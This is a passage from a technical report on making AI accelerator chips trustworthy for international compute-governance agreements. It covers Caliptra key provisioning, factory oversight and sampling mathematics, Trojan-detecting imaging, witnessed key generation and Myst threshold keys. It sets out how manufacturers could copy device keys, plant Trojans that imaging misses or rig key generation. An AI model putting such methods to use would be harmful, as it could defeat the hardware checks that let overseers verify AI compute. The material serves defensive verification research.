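The owner's records now identify the attacker as the genuine chip. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges the problem and tells owners not to rely on the initial identity alone during enrolment. It expects them to add field entropy in a "clean room environment". An owner could, for instance, connect directly to the chip in a room the owner controls. After enrolment, the owner should reject any other local identity that the initial identity endorses, unless the chip repeats the whole process.

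A direct connection keeps out a remote impostor, but it doesn't show what the chip did with the owner's random value. The specification assigns the mixing and burning to the surrounding processor, which the manufacturer designed. A dishonest manufacturer could make the processor ignore the owner's value and burn in a value it can predict. The owner would see a new key either way, and could not repeat the calculation to check it without knowing the device secret.

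Field entropy therefore protects against a manufacturer that copied secrets but otherwise built the chip honestly. It would also protect against a dishonest employee who stole a file of secrets, or a government that obtained one after the chips were sold. These forms of collusion are plausible, and easier than altering a circuit.

The remaining limits are mostly practical. Field entropy is optional, and if the owner doesn't add any, someone with the device secret can calculate the chip's local identity. Caliptra has no general service for revoking local identities, so CHIPS Alliance suggests that owners keep their own list of accepted keys or revoke a certificate authority higher in the chain. If an owner fills the fuses and later returns the chip to the manufacturer for repair, someone there could read them. A second-hand buyer may find no empty slots left for new entropy.

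### Firmware with two signatures

A manufacturer that destroyed every device secret could still sign malicious firmware. Caliptra requires the owner to sign the firmware as well, so the vendor can't install a malicious version by itself. At startup, the read-only code compares hashes of the vendor's and owner's public keys with those in the fuses, verifies both signatures and rejects any version older than the minimum recorded in the chip. Because the source code is public, a careful owner can build the firmware independently and compare the result with the vendor's before signing.

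The owner has this veto only if the chip's fuses contain a hash of the owner's key. If they don't, Caliptra takes the owner's key from the firmware package, so anyone who has a vendor-signed package could add their own key and signature. But Caliptra includes the owner's key in its attestation, so a verifier that knows the correct key can detect a substitute.

OpenTitan, the open security chip described earlier, divides this authority differently. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding flaws in root-of-trust code, describes its boot sequence. The read-only code checks the first changeable boot stage against the silicon creator's public keys, which are stored in write-once memory. That boot stage then checks the owner's firmware and restricts its access to sensitive parts of the chip. The owner's code can send that stage a request to change the minimum firmware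 version or transfer the chip to a new owner.

Ownership transfer lets a buyer take control of its own firmware without replacing the chip. But it leaves the creator's keys in place, and the chip doesn't require the owner's signature when it checks the creator's boot stage. If the creator signed a malicious boot stage and someone loaded it, the chip would accept it and run it underneath the owner's code. Caliptra protects owners better here because they have to sign the root of trust's own firmware.

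### When the owner is the suspect

Field entropy and dual signatures protect an owner from a manufacturer. A cloud customer or treaty inspector may also distrust the owner, who is often the operator. Dual signatures don't protect them if the owner and manufacturer collude, because the owner supplies the second signature on the firmware.

The owner's endorsement has the same weakness. Caliptra lets a chip's owner run its own certificate authority and endorse the chip's identities. If the owner is an honest cloud provider, its customers can reject any machine it has not enrolled, even if a dishonest manufacturer vouches for that machine. But a colluding provider could endorse a key that it holds in ordinary software.

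Field entropy doesn't prevent this either. Even if the partners can't calculate the real chip's local identity, they can use the device secret to derive the initial identity, invent a local identity and sign a certificate for it, as in a faked enrolment. An outside verifier who accepts any local identity endorsed by the initial one can't tell which key belongs to the chip.

The verifier would be better off performing the owner's tasks itself. An inspector could attend when a data centre commissions its chips, connect to each one directly, supply some of the field entropy and record the resulting public key. The verifier would then accept only the recorded keys, so copies of the device secrets would not be enough to forge an attestation, even if the operator and manufacturer worked together. Caliptra has more than one field entropy slot, so the operator and the inspector could each fill one.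 The inspector should record the key only after both have finished, because filling another slot changes the device's identity.

The verifier could similarly hold the key for the "owner" signature on firmware, so that the operator would need its approval for every update. Baker and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that a verifier should help decide which software a chip accepts, and Caliptra already has a place for the second key. A state might hesitate to accept this arrangement, since a rival that refused to sign could block urgent security fixes.

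CHIPS Alliance does not propose either arrangement. Both would take considerable work, because an inspector would have to handle every chip at least once and re-enrol it after each repair. The inspector would also need to know that it was connected to a real chip rather than an imitation. Both arrangements also assume that the manufacturer built the chip to mix in the entropy and check the signatures as the specification requires.

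### What Caliptra leaves to the manufacturer

The threat table in Caliptra's specification includes "malicious manufacturing", in which someone supplies false seeds or false field entropy during production. The listed defence is to scramble these values with a key built into the design. That helps against a factory worker who can read or write fuses but doesn't know the key. If the chips share one key, the company that designed them already knows it. If the key comes from a PUF instead, the company would have to read each chip's output, perhaps during testing. That is more work, but a firm with full access to its own chips may still be able to do it.

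CHIPS Alliance advises vendors to ask whether the people or machines that inject secrets could put the same secret in several chips, or use the obfuscation key to leak one. The specification leaves the answers to the vendors. Its scope excludes operational security during manufacturing, the fabricator's integration work, physical design, analogue circuits, and testing and initialisation after fabrication. The provisioning guide covers the factory sequence but not the security of the factory's systems, and a chip can qualify for the Caliptra trademark without following any of the guide.

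This is a reasonable way to limit a specification that many companies will use in different factories. But it means a verifier can learn about a chip's design from the Caliptra name, and very little about how the manufacturer provisioned it.

The exclusion of analogue circuits also affects the secrets themselves. Caliptra's public code processes random numbers, but the randomness has to come from a physical source that the manufacturer supplies. A manufacturer could therefore rig the random number generator, and an owner could read all of Caliptra's code without finding the problem, because the project does not publish that component.

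The surrounding processor can also send Caliptra false measurements. In the specification's passive mode, other parts of the processor measure their own code and send the results to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. The threat table lists false measurements but leaves the mitigation blank. In the newer subsystem mode, Caliptra checks more of the firmware itself, so it relies less on measurements from other components.

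### What reviewers found in the open code

Publishing a design helps only if someone examines it thoroughly. MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir, a system of AI agents that searches root-of-trust code for security flaws. Some of the team have worked on these projects. Lundin is affiliated with Caliptra, and Trippel also co-wrote the presentation on provisioning.

One agent studies the project and summarises which inputs each part of the code should trust. Others examine the source files one at a time and report possible flaws. Another agent merges duplicates, and a sceptical reviewer rejects weak reports. For each remaining report, an agent tries to write a test that triggers the flaw in the unmodified code.

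The researchers scanned six bodies of code from Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for servers' roots of trust. These contained about 72,200 lines, including circuit descriptions as well as firmware. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs:

| Code | Scans | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware | 9, using three AI models | 37 |
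| Caliptra firmware for the surrounding controller | 1 | 9 |
| Caliptra identity-derivation code | 1 | 0 |
| OpenTitan boot firmware | 1 | 3 |
| OpenTitan circuit design | 1 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT services | 1 | 10 |

There are probably fewer than 64 distinct bugs, because the 37 findings in Caliptra's runtime firmware come from repeated scans of the same code, and MacDonald and colleagues counted a bug each time a scan reported it. The term "security bug" also covers missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with a further ability, such as physical access.

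When more than one maintainer judged the same finding in the runtime firmware, pairs of maintainers agreed on whether it should count only 51% of the time. They scored −0.04 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers settled 26 disputes by checking the source code and the threat model. After this process, all 24 of Mjolnir's findings with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model counted as real. Leaving out every disputed finding leaves 18, all of them real.

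A second test measured how much Mjolnir misses. The researchers compiled 34 security bugs in a March 2026 release of Caliptra's core firmware, which developers fixed only after the AI models' training data ended. Mjolnir found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. The best single agent found 7 and 12 with the same models. With Flash, Mjolnir's file-by-file search noticed 18 of the bugs, but its reviewers wrongly dismissed 8 of them. Results also varied between scans. Five Flash scans of the runtime firmware reported 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. A clean result from one audit is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound.

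Several of the 34 bugs affected the protections described above. Caliptra's read-only code failed to lock the stored initial and local identity keys against overwriting. It also let someone program the device secret while a debugging signal was on. Another bug let an attacker bypass authentication for a firmware update. Only 5 of the 34 received public vulnerability numbers, and some of the others involved unfinished features or extra layers of defence.

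Four large companies had backed this code, and anyone could read it, yet it still contained dozens of flaws. A closed design wouldn't necessarily be safer, since it could have just as many flaws and fewer people looking for them. The flaws in this code suggest that a deliberate backdoor could pass for an ordinary mistake. A colluding manufacturer might not even have to plant one if it found a bug before anyone else and kept it secret. Flaws in a shared design also affect every company that adopts it.

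This kind of audit also examines only the published design. MacDonald and colleagues ran their tests on software models and simulators, not on a finished chip, and they assumed that any hardware outside the code under test follows its specification. Their circuit tests simulated individual modules rather than a whole chip. A manufacturer could add a Trojan after the design was complete, or connect Caliptra to a predictable source of random numbers, without changing any of the code they examined.

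One rejected finding shows how a model and a chip can differ. Mjolnir reported a flaw in the firmware for Caliptra's surrounding controller and demonstrated it on simulated hardware. Two maintainers rejected the report because the real circuit design blocks the access that the simulation allowed. A dishonest manufacturer could instead build a chip that is less secure than its model, and finding out would require examining the silicon.

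## Overseeing production and inspecting chips

A verifier who doubts a manufacturer can ask to watch the chips being made and to examine some of them afterwards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) sets out a detailed plan for doing this with flexHEG devices, in which a guarantee processor checks or restricts what an AI chip does. Rival states would rely on these devices in agreements with each other, so each would want evidence that nobody had tampered with them in the factory. An international body, people sent by each major state, or both could oversee production.

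*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar measures: on-site inspections of chip factories, a cap on how many chips they make, a rule that they make only authorised designs, and checks that new AI chips contain the agreed control mechanisms. Military purchasing offers a partial precedent. A working group of NDIA, a US defence-industry association, studied practical ways to trust commercial chip factories and recommended a new review process for approving their use for selected military chips. But a treaty inspector would have less leverage in a rival's factory, or in one that a rival also depends on, than a defence ministry has over its own suppliers.

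### From the production line to the customer

Aarne and Petrie's measures cover each stage until a finished device reaches its customer:

| Measure | What the overseers do | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Locked equipment | Set machines to make only the agreed design, unless a representative authorises another | Alter several machines or obtain a false authorisation |
| People and cameras on site | Keep one representative of each major bloc present, control access and check staff for links to intelligence agencies | Work unnoticed, or corrupt the representatives of every bloc |
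| Independent testing | Have someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor | Control the tester, or make a change that the tests don't reveal |
| Random choice of test site | Send chips from each production line to different sites by lot | Rig the draw so that bad chips go to a friendly site |
| Sealed transport | Ship parts in tamper-evident packaging | Open and reseal the packaging without leaving a trace |
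| Detailed examination of a sample | Take about one finished device in 1,000 for much more thorough tests | Hope the sample contains no bad chips, or that the tests miss them |
| Random choice of customer | Give each customer a random collection of devices | Rig this draw too, or make enough bad chips for some to arrive by chance |

Inspectors would feed the sampled devices large numbers of unexpected inputs to see whether they misbehave. They would tamper with some to check that the devices disable themselves as designed. They would also image the circuits in detail, though Aarne and Petrie allow them to image only some of the sample because imaging is expensive. Security researchers could also obtain randomly chosen devices to attack.

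The rules of the oversight system would be public. Aarne and Petrie reason that the main adversaries are the participating states, who would know the rules anyway, so secrecy would mostly keep out independent critics. The overseers would invite outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the production process, and would reward any that succeeded. Devices that failed testing would be destroyed at a trusted site. A registry would list factories, chipmaking machines and finished devices, and inspectors would make random visits to check, for example, that a machine was still on its registered production line.

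Aarne and Petrie believe an attacker would find it extremely difficult to get even a small number of chips past all these layers. They expect that an imperfect version of the system would be enough to make attackers look for an easier route than the factory.

They may overestimate how many layers an attacker has to defeat. If a Trojan stays inactive until it receives a rare signal, an honest tester will probably pass the chip, so the attacker doesn't need to control a test site or rig the draw. Locked machines also don't protect against a backdoor in the agreed design, since they will reproduce it in every chip.

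The random draws also work much better against attackers who need to get several bad chips through than against those who need only one. Suppose attackers control two of ten test sites, and each chip is equally likely to go to any of the ten. A single bad chip has a 20% chance of going to one of those two sites, while five bad chips have about a 0.03% chance of all going there.

### The chance of catching a bad chip

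Sampling is also weak against a single bad chip. Suppose an attacker slips *n* bad chips into production, and inspectors pick each chip with probability *p*. Each bad chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*. If the picks are independent, all *n* escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and otherwise the sample contains at least one:

```
P(sample contains a bad chip) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote. They mislabel it as the chance that the sample contains no bad chips, but correctly conclude that at a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, inspectors have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 bad chips. The chance is slightly higher if inspectors take a fixed number of chips from a batch instead of picking each one independently.

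The inspectors also have to recognise a bad chip when they see one. If they do so with probability *d*, they catch each bad chip with probability *pd*, and the formula becomes:

```
P(inspectors catch a bad chip) = 1 − (1 − pd)^n
```

At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000 it gives these results:

| Bad chips | Inspectors always recognise one (d = 1) | Half the time (d = 0.5) | One time in ten (d = 0.1) |
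|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

If inspectors image only part of the sample, they are less likely to catch changes that only an image would reveal. If they image one sampled chip in ten, the effective sampling rate is 1 in 10,000, and their chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad chips falls from 63% to 10%.

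The table also assumes that inspectors have an independent chance of recognising the problem in each bad chip, which may not be true if every bad chip contains the same Trojan. Suppose a method always reveals half of all possible Trojans and never reveals the other half. If 10,000 chips contain the same Trojan, the formula gives a 99% chance of detection, but the real chance is about 50%, because the sample will almost certainly include a bad chip and detection then depends on which Trojan the attacker chose. An attacker who knows the method will choose one that it misses.

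The number of bad chips an attacker needs depends on the aim. Breaking a rule about training powerful models would require many, according to Aarne and Petrie. A few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or deployment, though only on a small scale. Stealing a powerful model from the protected system might take just one. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI computing as thousands of chips running for several months. If a secret training run needed 3,000 bad chips, a sample of 1 in 1,000 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one chip were bad, inspectors would have to sample 95% of production to have the same chance of picking it, and detailed imaging destroys the chips.

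Assigning chips to customers at random helps because an attacker may have to make many bad chips to get one to the right place. Suppose a colluding operator buys 1% of production and needs one bad chip. To give it a 90% chance of receiving one, its partners would have to plant about 230, and the inspectors' sample would have about a 21% chance of including at least one of them. If the operator bought 20% of production, its partners would need to plant only 11, and the inspectors' chance of sampling one would drop to about 1%. The measure is therefore weakest against the largest buyers, which are also likely to have the most to gain from cheating on an agreement.

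Ansari argues that defences against a state don't have to be perfect if tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, and compares this with how the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. A state that compromised an entire production run would leave evidence in every chip. A sample would almost certainly include a compromised chip, so detection would depend on what inspectors could see in it.

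### What an image has to match

Inspectors need to know what a chip should look like. As Flashbots explains, designers write code that describes a chip's logic. Software turns this code into a list of connected logic gates, and then into a layout, a many-layered picture that the fabricator prints in silicon. Reviewers of an open design read the code, but inspectors with a microscope see the printed layout, so someone has to check that the layout follows from the code. Baker and colleagues list doing this check from a scan of the chip as an open research problem.

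Fabricators also keep layouts secret. A designer needs the fabricator's kit of building blocks to produce a layout. The kit reveals details of the manufacturing process, so the designer agrees not to publish the kit or the layout. Flashbots found that the most advanced process with a published kit was at 130 nanometres, while the state of the art was around 2 nanometres. These figures name generations of chipmaking technology, and smaller numbers mean more tightly packed transistors.

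Flashbots suggests giving a committee confidential access to the kit and the layout. The members would publicly confirm that the layout follows from the open code and that an image of a real chip matches the layout. Inspectors could then use that image as a reference for other chips. Flashbots thinks one honest member would be enough to establish a good reference. But the fabricator would choose the members, and it might refuse to let anyone image its chips.

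Without a reference, inspectors can still compare chips with each other and investigate any that differ. This could expose a few altered chips, but not a Trojan present in all of them.

Imaging chips will not reveal a backdoor in the agreed design, because the chips will match that design. Aarne and Petrie therefore want rival states to jointly review the design or create a new one, and to justify each choice in detail. They cite speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They expect a review to work better for a guarantee processor's logic and software than for its tamper-resistant enclosure, because physical security is a less established science and harder to verify mathematically.

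### How well imaging finds planted changes

The most detailed imaging methods destroy the chip. Technicians strip away its packaging and layers, photographing the layers with a scanning electron microscope. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues tested how reliably such images reveal changes to a chip. They used Puschner and colleagues' public 2023 image set, which covers four chips made with 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes.

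Designers build chips like these from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple function. For the 2023 study, a few cells in each chip differed from the layout given to the analysts, who had to find them. Puschner and colleagues compared each cell with a picture of the type that the layout called for. Every change they missed and most of their false alarms were in the 28-nanometre chip. They could not establish whether the cause was blurred images or cells that looked too similar.

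Dorschel and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two explanations by looking at vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 examples and kept only the dots that most of them shared, which removed much of the noise. They checked the resulting patterns by hand and had to correct fewer than 10%. Their method compares a cell with the patterns of all the types and raises an alarm if another type fits clearly better than the one in the layout. A stray dot lowers the cell's match with every type, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm.

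The new method detected every planted change in all four chips. It also raised fewer false alarms than the earlier methods on three of them. It did worse on the 65-nanometre chip, where it often misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias.

Dorschel and colleagues also ran a tougher test, because the planted changes had not been chosen to be hard to see. For each chip, they found the ten pairs of cells that looked most alike but did different things, and measured how often their method would miss a swap within a pair. Similarity is the share of vias that match, and a score of 1 means the method cannot tell the two cells apart.

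| Process | Average similarity of different cells | Pairs scoring 1 | Missed swaps among the ten most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | Almost none, except in the pair scoring 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | About 20% or fewer for eight pairs, about 50% for two |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | The pair scoring 1 was indistinguishable; two other pairs also caused trouble |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | Very many in the five pairs scoring 1, far fewer in the others |

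Some alterations therefore escape this kind of imaging. Averaging many examples of each cell had removed most of the noise, so Dorschel and colleagues conclude that the problem lies largely in the cells themselves and that sharper pictures of the same kind may not solve it. In the sampling formula, *d* was 1 for the changes planted in 2023 but close to 0 for a few swaps that a knowledgeable attacker might choose, so examining more chips would not help with those swaps.

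For these results, Dorschel and colleagues assumed an honest designer and an attacker who could only swap one standard cell for another. A fully malicious fabricator could do much more, and they consider that problem extremely hard. But they used only images. Specialised microscopy might distinguish some of the look-alike cells, though it would be costly to apply across a whole chip, and electrical tests might catch some swaps that images miss.

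They also suggest that designers identify the look-alike cells in advance and leave them out of a security-critical chip, which can be done with little effect on its size or speed. The states that agree on a standard guarantee processor could require this before production starts. Other attempts to make layouts safer in advance have had limited success. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the best-optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the experts could exploit.

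Leading AI chips use much finer processes than the four chips in the imaging study, and Flashbots expects Trojans to become harder to find as features shrink. Finer features do have the advantage of making a chip harder to probe for its secrets. A guarantee processor on its own piece of silicon could use an older process that inspectors can image more reliably, but a root of trust built into an AI accelerator has to use the accelerator's process.

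### Inspecting chips without destroying them

Destructive imaging ruins the chip, so the customer never receives one that has been inspected this way. Flashbots is interested in infrared imaging because infrared light passes through silicon and leaves the chip usable. X-ray methods can produce much better images, but the most advanced need a machine the size of a building.

Infrared light does not pass through metal, so the image shows roughly where there are no transistors but does not show the wiring above them. It can reveal only fairly large additions. Flashbots hopes to cover the rest with other tests. Functional tests could catch a Trojan that is always active, and one that waits for a signal may need enough extra circuitry to be visible in the image. For example, comparing a 64-bit number with a fixed value takes more than 100 logic gates. Nobody has yet proved a minimum size for a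 Trojan that could evade the other tests, and Flashbots lists that proof among its open problems.

A weak method can still be valuable if inspectors can apply it to every chip. Suppose, for illustration, that infrared imaging recognised a bad chip one time in ten. If only one chip were bad, inspectors who imaged every chip would have a 10% chance of catching it. Inspectors who destructively imaged 1 chip in 1,000 would have a 0.1% chance, even if that method never missed a bad chip it examined.

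Infrared imaging needs a clear view of the back of the chip, and common protections such as epoxy coatings and tamper-evident meshes block that view. Someone could add the protections after inspection, but then a second inspector couldn't repeat the check. Flashbots suggests sending randomly chosen chips to another inspector uncovered, or destroying a few more as a check.

### Choosing the inspectors and the chips

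*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys threats to chips from design through manufacturing, along with existing countermeasures, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It proposes several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most damage. Neutral third parties would verify the chips, and manufacturers would share data with them through methods that protect trade secrets.

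Guarantee processors and the roots of trust in AI chips would presumably belong in the strictest tier. Stricter checks mean examining more chips, examining them more closely, or both. Raising the sampling rate from 0.1% to 3% would increase the chance of picking at least one of 100 bad chips from 10% to 95%. Sampling 3% may be affordable for a small security chip. For 4 million H100 accelerators at $30,000 each, destroying 0.1% would cost $120 million, and destroying 3% would cost $3.6 billion. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes avoiding this expense with a system that can be added to existing AI hardware and does not require deep inspection of silicon.

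An inspector could be lazy or collude with the manufacturer. Flashbots proposes assigning chips to registered inspectors at random, so that a manufacturer cannot predict who will examine which chip. The inspectors would publish signed reports of passes and failures. A second inspector would check every reported Trojan and a random selection of the chips that passed. The organisers could also include chips they knew to be bad, to test whether inspectors reported them.

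False accusations are harder to deal with. Destructive imaging destroys the evidence, and Flashbots notes that nothing ties the resulting pictures to a particular chip. An inspector could frame a manufacturer, and a state caught cheating could claim the pictures were fake. Flashbots suggests microscopes that sign their own images, but everyone would then have to trust the microscopes' makers. Having inspectors from both sides present during imaging seems simpler.

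### What inspection can show about a copied key

A copied key, unlike a Trojan, may leave no mark on the chip. In that case *d* is zero, and the sampling formula gives a zero chance of detection even if inspectors examine every chip. Aarne and Petrie's list of production measures includes none specific to how chips receive their secrets, although cameras and on-site representatives could cover that stage too.

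Imaging can still provide indirect evidence by showing how a chip can get its key. Flashbots describes a memory whose only write connection comes from the chip's own random number generator. The chip also disables every other way of reading the generator, such as the access used in testing. If inspectors found these features in the layout, they would know that factory equipment could not have injected the key. But they would not know whether someone had read the key before the protections were in place, or whether the generator's output was predictable.

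If a chip creates its key only when a verifier inspects it or the operator receives it, the companies that handled the chip earlier had no key to copy. Flashbots counts this as an advantage of a random number generator over a physically unclonable function (PUF), whose output can be read as soon as fabrication ends. Flashbots would use both so that an attacker has to compromise two keys.

### Generating keys in front of witnesses

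A verifier could also insist on being present when the chip creates its key. Combining late key generation with the on-site representatives that Aarne and Petrie propose would give a procedure along these lines:

1. The chips arrive without device secrets. Both sides choose some at random for imaging.
2. Representatives of both sides connect each remaining chip to equipment that both have examined.
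3. The chip generates a random number. Each side adds a random number of its own, which it keeps hidden from the other. The chip derives its device secret from all three.
4. The chip reports its public key, and both sides record and sign it.
5. The equipment permanently closes the chip's test access.

Even if the manufacturer had rigged the chip's generator and shared everything with the operator, they could not calculate the secret because they would lack the verifier's random number. The signed list of public keys would also make false endorsements useless.

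The procedure fails if the chip secretly ignores the verifier's number. The witnesses could test for this before step 5 by picking some chips at random and making them reveal their random numbers. Both sides would also reveal their own numbers for those chips and repeat the calculation. The same inputs always produce the same key, so a different result would expose a chip that had ignored the verifier's number. The witnesses would then destroy the tested chips. This check follows the same sampling formula as imaging, so it would work well against thousands of such chips but badly against one. It also requires a test mode that can reveal secrets, and the witnesses would need to be sure that step 5 had disabled it.

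Witnesses cannot see what happens inside a chip. A chip containing a Trojan could follow the procedure correctly and later leak the secret to the operator. Finding the Trojan would require imaging the chip, so an oversight regime needs both witnesses and imaging.

Witnessing is much less convincing if factory equipment injects the keys, because witnesses can't see whether the equipment stores a copy. If the chip generates its own key, they only have to confirm that nothing except the public key leaves the chip.

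The witnesses would also have to watch every chip being provisioned, since inspectors may have no way to check for copied keys later. If each chip took one minute, a single station running nonstop would need about seven and a half years to provision 4 million chips, and 100 stations would need about four weeks. This would be a large operation, but its cost would probably be manageable compared with the cost of the chips.

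Chips already in data centres received their secrets without such witnesses. If a chip can take new random data from its owner, as Caliptra allows, inspectors could still help create a new identity for it. They can't do this for a chip whose only identity comes from a secret the factory fused into it.

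## Splitting keys among chips from different manufacturers

Inspectors may never find a bad chip, especially if its only flaw is that someone copied its key. Another approach is to build a device that stays secure even with bad chips inside it. In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) proposed such a design, called Myst, which divides a private key among several chips from different suppliers so that no chip ever holds the whole key. They claim that the key stays secret as long as at least one chip is uncompromised, even if nobody can tell which one.

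They assume an adversary who may have put Trojans in all but one of the chips, can make those chips work together, and can read or alter every message between chips. The key would stay secret even if every chip had a Trojan, provided that the chips served adversaries who did not cooperate. For example, if one chip contained an American backdoor and another a Chinese one, neither government could obtain the whole key without the other's help.

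Myst relies on threshold cryptography, which divides a key among several holders so that a set number of them must act together to use it. The prototype requires every chip in a group to take part, which is the strictest setting.

### Creating a key that no chip knows

Myst uses elliptic-curve cryptography, which starts from a public point G on a curve. Multiplying G by a secret number x gives another point, xG, which can serve as a public key. Computing xG is quick, but working back from xG to x is infeasible when the numbers are large enough. Points can also be added, so 5G + 11G = 16G. Chips can therefore add their public points to get the public key for the sum of their secret numbers, and nobody has to calculate that sum.

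The chips create a key together in five steps:

1. Each chip draws a random number, its share of the private key, and multiplies G by it to get the public part.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its public part. This is its commitment.
3. When every chip has all the hashes, the chips send each other the public parts.
4. Each chip hashes the public parts it received and stops if any of them doesn't match its commitment.
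5. Each chip adds up the public parts to get the joint public key.

```
private key = x1 + x2 + ... + xk   (mod n)
public key  = x1·G + x2·G + ... + xk·G
```

Here k is the number of chips and "mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n. In the prototype n is close to 2²⁵⁶, but take n = 23 as a small example. If three chips draw 5, 11 and 20, the shares add up to 36, so the private key is 13. If the manufacturers of the chips holding 5 and 11 collude and learn those shares, they can work out that the key is 16 plus the third share, mod 23. The third share could be any number from 0 to 22, and each would give a different key, so all 23 keys remain equally likely. They could find the right one by testing all 23 against the public key, but they could not test the roughly 2²⁵⁶ possible keys in the prototype.

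Without the commitments, the last chip could set the key. Suppose the third chip waits until it has received the public parts 5G and 11G, and is built to make the private key 7. It sends 7G − 5G − 11G, which equals 14G when n is 23. The three parts now add up to 7G, so the third chip has the whole private key without having the other two shares. Committing first prevents this, because the chip has to fix its public part before it receives the others. If it sends a different one later, the hash won't match. A bad chip can still stop the process by not finishing, but it can't set the key to a value it already has.

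### Using the key without putting it together

To encrypt a message, represented as a point M, the sender picks a random number r and sends two points, rG and M + rY, where Y is the joint public key. Each chip multiplies rG by its share and returns the negative of the result. The host, the computer that requested the decryption, adds the returned points to M + rY, which leaves M.

In the small example, Y is 13G. If r is 3, the second point is M + 39G, or M + 16G. The chips return −15G, −33G and −60G, which add up to −108G, or −16G. The host adds this to the second point and gets M. The chips never receive the message, and the host never receives the key or any of its shares.

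Signing also works by addition. Each chip draws a fresh random number and multiplies G by it, and the host adds the resulting points to get a point R. The host sends R and a hash of the message to every chip, along with the number of the request. Each chip hashes these together to get a number e, then returns its random number minus e times its key share:

| | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C | Sum (mod 23) |
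|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key share | 5 | 11 | 20 | 13 |
| Fresh random number | 4 | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| Partial signature if e = 6 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 6 |

The signature consists of the sum and e, which are both 6 here. A verifier calculates 6G + 6Y = 84G, which equals 15G in this group. This is R, so repeating the chips' hash gives e again, and the signature is valid. The verifier needs only the joint public key, and the signature looks the same as one from a single chip.

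This is a Schnorr signature, which suits Myst because its parts can be added together. Many existing roots of trust use other types of signature. AMD's attestations, for example, use ECDSA, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*. ECDSA signatures are harder to produce jointly, though newer threshold methods exist.

To save time when signing, Myst's chips calculate their random points in advance and the host stores them. In 2022, Dufka, Sedlacek and Svenda reported in *SHINE* that this exposes Myst to an attack that Drijvers and colleagues published in 2019. An attacker who can open many signing sessions at once can combine the chips' answers into a signature on a message the chips never agreed to sign. Myst's security proof covers only a constant number of signing requests, but the prototype prepared points for thousands.

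Svenda had also worked on Myst. In the repair, each chip encrypts its prepared points and releases the decryption keys one at a time, using a counter to reject older points. Dufka and colleagues tested this on five smart-card models from two makers. Signing took 472 to 842 milliseconds, and the repair accounted for at most 45 milliseconds of that.

### The prototype

Mavroudis and colleagues built a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips, arranged in 40 groups of three. A programmable controller passes messages between the chips. It could be malicious too, so the chips sign their messages and encrypt the confidential ones.

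| Operation | Time for one request | Requests per second with all 40 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption | 119 ms | 315 |
| Signing | About 517 ms, plus 169 ms of preparation beforehand | 77 |
| Key generation | 303 ms longer with three chips than with one | Not reported |

The paper reports that decryption and signing take a group of cards less than 1% longer than a single card of the same kind. The difference is small because the cards in a group work simultaneously. But three cards are doing the work of one, so 120 cards working separately could handle about three times as many requests. The figure also doesn't show how Myst compares with a fast commercial security module or with the root of trust in an AI chip. Half a second per signature would be slow for a busy server, but probably acceptable for a chip that attests a few times an hour.

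It is less clear whether the chips came from different manufacturers. Mavroudis and colleagues write that each group contained smart cards from different manufacturers, but they don't name the models. They list NXP, STMicroelectronics, Samsung, Infineon and Athena as companies with their own factories, but don't say whose chips were on the board. According to the description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Myst*, the public code is a technology demonstrator that needs only one real smart card, since software can simulate the others. The prototype is therefore good evidence that the method runs at a usable speed on cheap chips, but weaker evidence that anyone has assembled a set from different manufacturers.

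### How much an extra chip helps

Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the security of a group with this formula:

```
Pr[secure] = 1 − Pr[error]^k
```

If each chip has a 10% chance of being compromised, whether by accident or on purpose, a key held on one chip is secure with a probability of 90%. Splitting the key between two chips raises this to 99%, and using three raises it to 99.9%. Even if each chip had a 50% chance of being compromised, ten chips would exceed 99.9%. The chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of chips, while the cost rises linearly.

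The formula assumes that chips are compromised independently. If there were also a 2% chance that a single event, such as a government order or a flaw in a shared design, compromised all the chips together, three chips would be secure with a probability of about 97.9%, and adding more chips could not raise it above 98%. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that if all the chips come from one design house, Myst protects only against attacks during fabrication. They also say there is no accepted way to estimate Pr[error], and that buyers of off-the-shelf chips rarely know enough about how the chips were made.

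The formula covers secrecy but not availability. If every chip has to take part, any one of them can stop the device. A lower threshold makes the device harder to stop but makes the key easier to steal. The table assumes that each chip independently has a 10% chance of being bad:

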